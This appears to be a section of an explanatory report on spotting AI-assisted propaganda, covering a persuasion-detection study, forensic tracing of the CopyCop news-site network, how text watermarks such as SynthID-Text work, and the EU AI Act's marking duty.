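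### AI use, persuasion and deception

Even a perfect detector would show only whether a language model had helped produce a text, not whether the text was deceptive. It would correctly flag a letter that a refugee had asked a chatbot to put into good English and pass the articles that the Burke Institute copied from real scholars. It could show that ChatGPT was used on a column by one of the invented Iranian freelancers, but thousands of honest writers also use ChatGPT. False names, hidden sponsors and invented supporters are facts about a text's origin and may not be detectable from its wording.

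Some researchers look for persuasion instead of machine authorship. For *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) built Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 generated texts in six languages. They started from human-written news passages, diplomats' posts on X and arguments from ChangeMyView that earlier researchers had marked as persuasive. Four language models then paraphrased each text, made its persuasion stronger or subtler, or wrote a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary.

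The team next asked four models whether each text was persuasive, and scored the answers with F1, a measure that falls when a classifier misses persuasive texts or flags others by mistake. In English, F1 was almost the same for paraphrases as for the human originals. It was about 5 percent higher when a model had strengthened the persuasion, nearly 10 percent higher when a model had written freely, and about 20 percent lower for the subtle versions. The pattern was the same in the other five languages.

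A classifier would be right not to flag a text that was no longer persuasive after rewriting, so it matters whether the subtle versions were still persuasive. Two trained annotators checked 400 of the English texts from all four methods. They agreed that 88 percent were accurate, persuasive and true to the instructions, and most of the failures were small factual changes. The subtle texts therefore probably still argued for something, but Modzelewski and colleagues did not test whether these texts changed anyone's mind.

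This kind of classifier could help researchers find propaganda that poses as neutral news. It is much less useful for columns and public comments, which are supposed to persuade, because a tool that flags text for arguing would flag nearly all of them.

### Tracing a whole campaign

Investigators can learn more from thousands of texts than from one. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites belonging to CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites. They compared these with 2,385 human-written articles from the same year, supplied by the publisher of the newspaper *Ouest-France*.

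The best evidence was text that the operators had carelessly left in. On 50 of the 84 sites, at least one article still contained text the model had generated about its own task. Some had stray English phrases, and others included an introduction presenting the model as an expert with decades of experience. One article ended with a ten-point checklist that marked each instruction as followed, including instructions to remove references to other media, condemn President Macron and President Zelensky, and speak well of Vladimir Putin.

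Such a checklist is far more informative than a detector's score because it shows both that a model produced the article and what somebody had asked for. Several of the instructions matched patterns across the collection. For instance, about 11 percent of sentences in the CopyCop articles contained quotations, compared with 32 percent in the *Ouest-France* articles, as would be expected if the model had been instructed to leave out other media. Nearly 10 percent of the CopyCop articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 percent of the human-written ones.

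Another language model searched for the leftover instructions and flagged 238 articles, about 9 percent of the total. This count is approximate because nobody checked the model's results against a set of articles that people had labelled. The differences in style could also come from comparing propaganda with ordinary journalism, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote the texts.

Icard and colleagues then tried to identify the model. They relied on an earlier finding that language models change machine-written text less than human-written text when asked to rewrite it. If a model from Meta's Llama 3 family had written the articles, as Recorded Future had concluded, models from that family should make fewer changes to them than to the *Ouest-France* articles. All three Llama models did, but so did two related to Mistral, a French company's open-weight model, and the effect was strongest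 for Mistral itself. The test therefore supports Recorded Future's conclusion without ruling out another model.

Most of these methods need a large collection of text that investigators already suspect, so an editor who receives one polished column can't use them. A more careful operator would also delete the leftover instructions. The methods are useful for connecting sites to one another and documenting what a campaign was trying to do.

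### How a watermark works

Detectors look for existing differences between human and machine-written text. A watermark is a difference that the company running the model adds on purpose. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method simple enough to work through by hand.

Before the model picks each word, a secret rule uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a favoured group and the rest. After "a", the favoured group might contain "large" but not "big", and after "the" it might contain "big" but not "large". The program then slightly raises the scores of the favoured words and picks the next word as usual. Readers notice nothing, because both words fit. Anyone who has the rule can later reconstruct the favoured group at every step and count how many words in the text came from it, without needing the model.

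A larger boost makes the pattern stronger. One setting in the paper multiplies the odds of a favoured word by about 7.4. If "large" and "big" were equally likely and only "large" was favoured, its probability would rise from 50 to 88 percent. The boost has little effect where only one word makes sense. If "Obama" has a 99.9 percent chance of following "Barack" and is not in the favoured group, its chance stays above 99 percent. This protects the quality of the writing, but predictable passages carry hardly any watermark as a result.

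To test for a watermark, the software compares the number of favoured words with what chance would produce:

$$z = \frac{G - gT}{\sqrt{Tg(1-g)}}$$

$G$ is the number of favoured words in the text, $T$ is the number of words scored, and $g$ is the share of the vocabulary in the favoured group. Suppose a column has 200 words and half the vocabulary is favoured at each step. A person who doesn't know the rule should use about 100 favoured words. If the column has 130, then

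$$z = \frac{130 - 100}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} = \frac{30}{7.07} = 4.24.$$

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating any text with $z$ above 4 as watermarked. A human-written text would exceed that threshold by chance about three times in 100,000. Among the 9,900 people in the earlier example, the expected number of wrong flags would be 0.3, compared with 8 for a detector that wrongly flags 0.08 percent of human-written texts. Unlike a detector's error rate, this rate is calculated, so it shouldn't depend on the writer's first language or on how polished the prose is.

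The calculation assumes that each word is drawn independently. If a person repeats a phrase that contains a favoured word, the count rises every time, so a repetitive human text could be flagged as machine-written. Counting each repeated phrase only once removes most of this problem.

Length matters here too, as the number of favoured words needed for $z$ to exceed 4 shows:

| Words scored | Expected by chance | Needed | Share of the text |
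|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 19 | 95% |
| 50 | 25 | 40 | 80% |
| 200 | 100 | 129 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 564 | 56% |

In a test with a small open model, watermarked texts of 200 tokens contained on average about 160 tokens that the watermark favours, and the software recognised 98.4 percent of the texts. Most of the texts it missed were predictable passages, such as text the model had memorised. A 600-word column would normally be long enough to recognise, but a two-sentence product review would often be too short.

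### SynthID-Text

Google has used a text watermark on a large scale since 2024. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, SynthID-Text, which picks words by a kind of knockout tournament. In a three-round example, the model first draws eight candidates for the next word according to its usual probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. A secret rule gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The candidates are then paired, and the higher score in each pair wins, with ties broken at random. Two more rounds with new scores leave the one word that goes into the text.

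The winning words tend to have high scores, so watermarked text has a higher average score than human-written text. Because every candidate comes from the model's own probabilities and the secret scores are random, the tournament doesn't change how often each word is chosen, averaged over all possible scores. Kirchenbauer's boost lacks this property because it changes the probabilities directly.

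To test whether users noticed the watermark, Google compared about 20 million Gemini chatbot responses with and without it. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01 and 0.02 percentage points, well within chance. In a separate test, the tournament slowed a model by less than 1 percent. Google added the watermark to Gemini and, in October 2024, released the software to other developers (Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024)). Google DeepMind (2024) had warned in May that the technology was not a complete solution.

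These results answer two common objections to watermarks, that they spoil the writing and require too much computation. They are weaker evidence of how well the watermark works on opinion text in circulation. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can also increase certainty. Greater certainty leaves fewer word choices for embedding a watermark, so the method may become harder to use as models improve.

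### The European marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to add a machine-readable mark, which serves the same purpose and must be as effective and reliable as is technically feasible. The duty doesn't cover tools that only help with standard editing or that leave the user's text substantially unchanged, which partly avoids the problem of mixed authorship. The grace period has only just ended, so it is too early to tell how well the marks work in practice.

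The Act doesn't prescribe a watermark in the wording. A provider might also attach information to a file, but that is of little use for opinion text, because people copy the text from a chat window into an email or a web form, which preserves a pattern in the wording but not the attached information.

It is difficult to check from outside whether a provider is complying with a watermarking requirement. A tester who doesn't know the watermark's secret rule can ask a model to choose between words in many contexts and look for the shifts that a watermark would cause. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) warns that a model's natural preference for certain words can look like a watermark in such a test. An authority would do better to get the rule, or access to the detection software, from the provider.

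Editors would also need help from the companies that provide the models. Each company can use its own secret rule to watermark text, so an editor with a suspicious column might have to check it with every company's software. Making that software public would let anyone check a text, but it would also reveal information that helps people defeat the watermark. Rewriting a text weakens its watermark and makes detectors less reliable.

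The largest gap in watermarking is open-weight models. The watermark is added as a program picks each word, and a downloaded model runs on a computer the developer doesn't control. CopyCop runs its own models, so its articles would carry a watermark only if its operators wanted one. The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Watermarks are still worth having on the large hosted services, because the people behind the Iranian columns and many other operations used those services even though they had alternatives.

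Dathathri and colleagues mention another approach that also needs the provider's cooperation. The company keeps everything its model writes and searches the collection for a match when somebody sends in a text. Unlike a simple watermark, a match could lead to the account that requested the column, and from there to the person or organisation behind it. The drawback is that storing every user's chatbot output compromises privacy.
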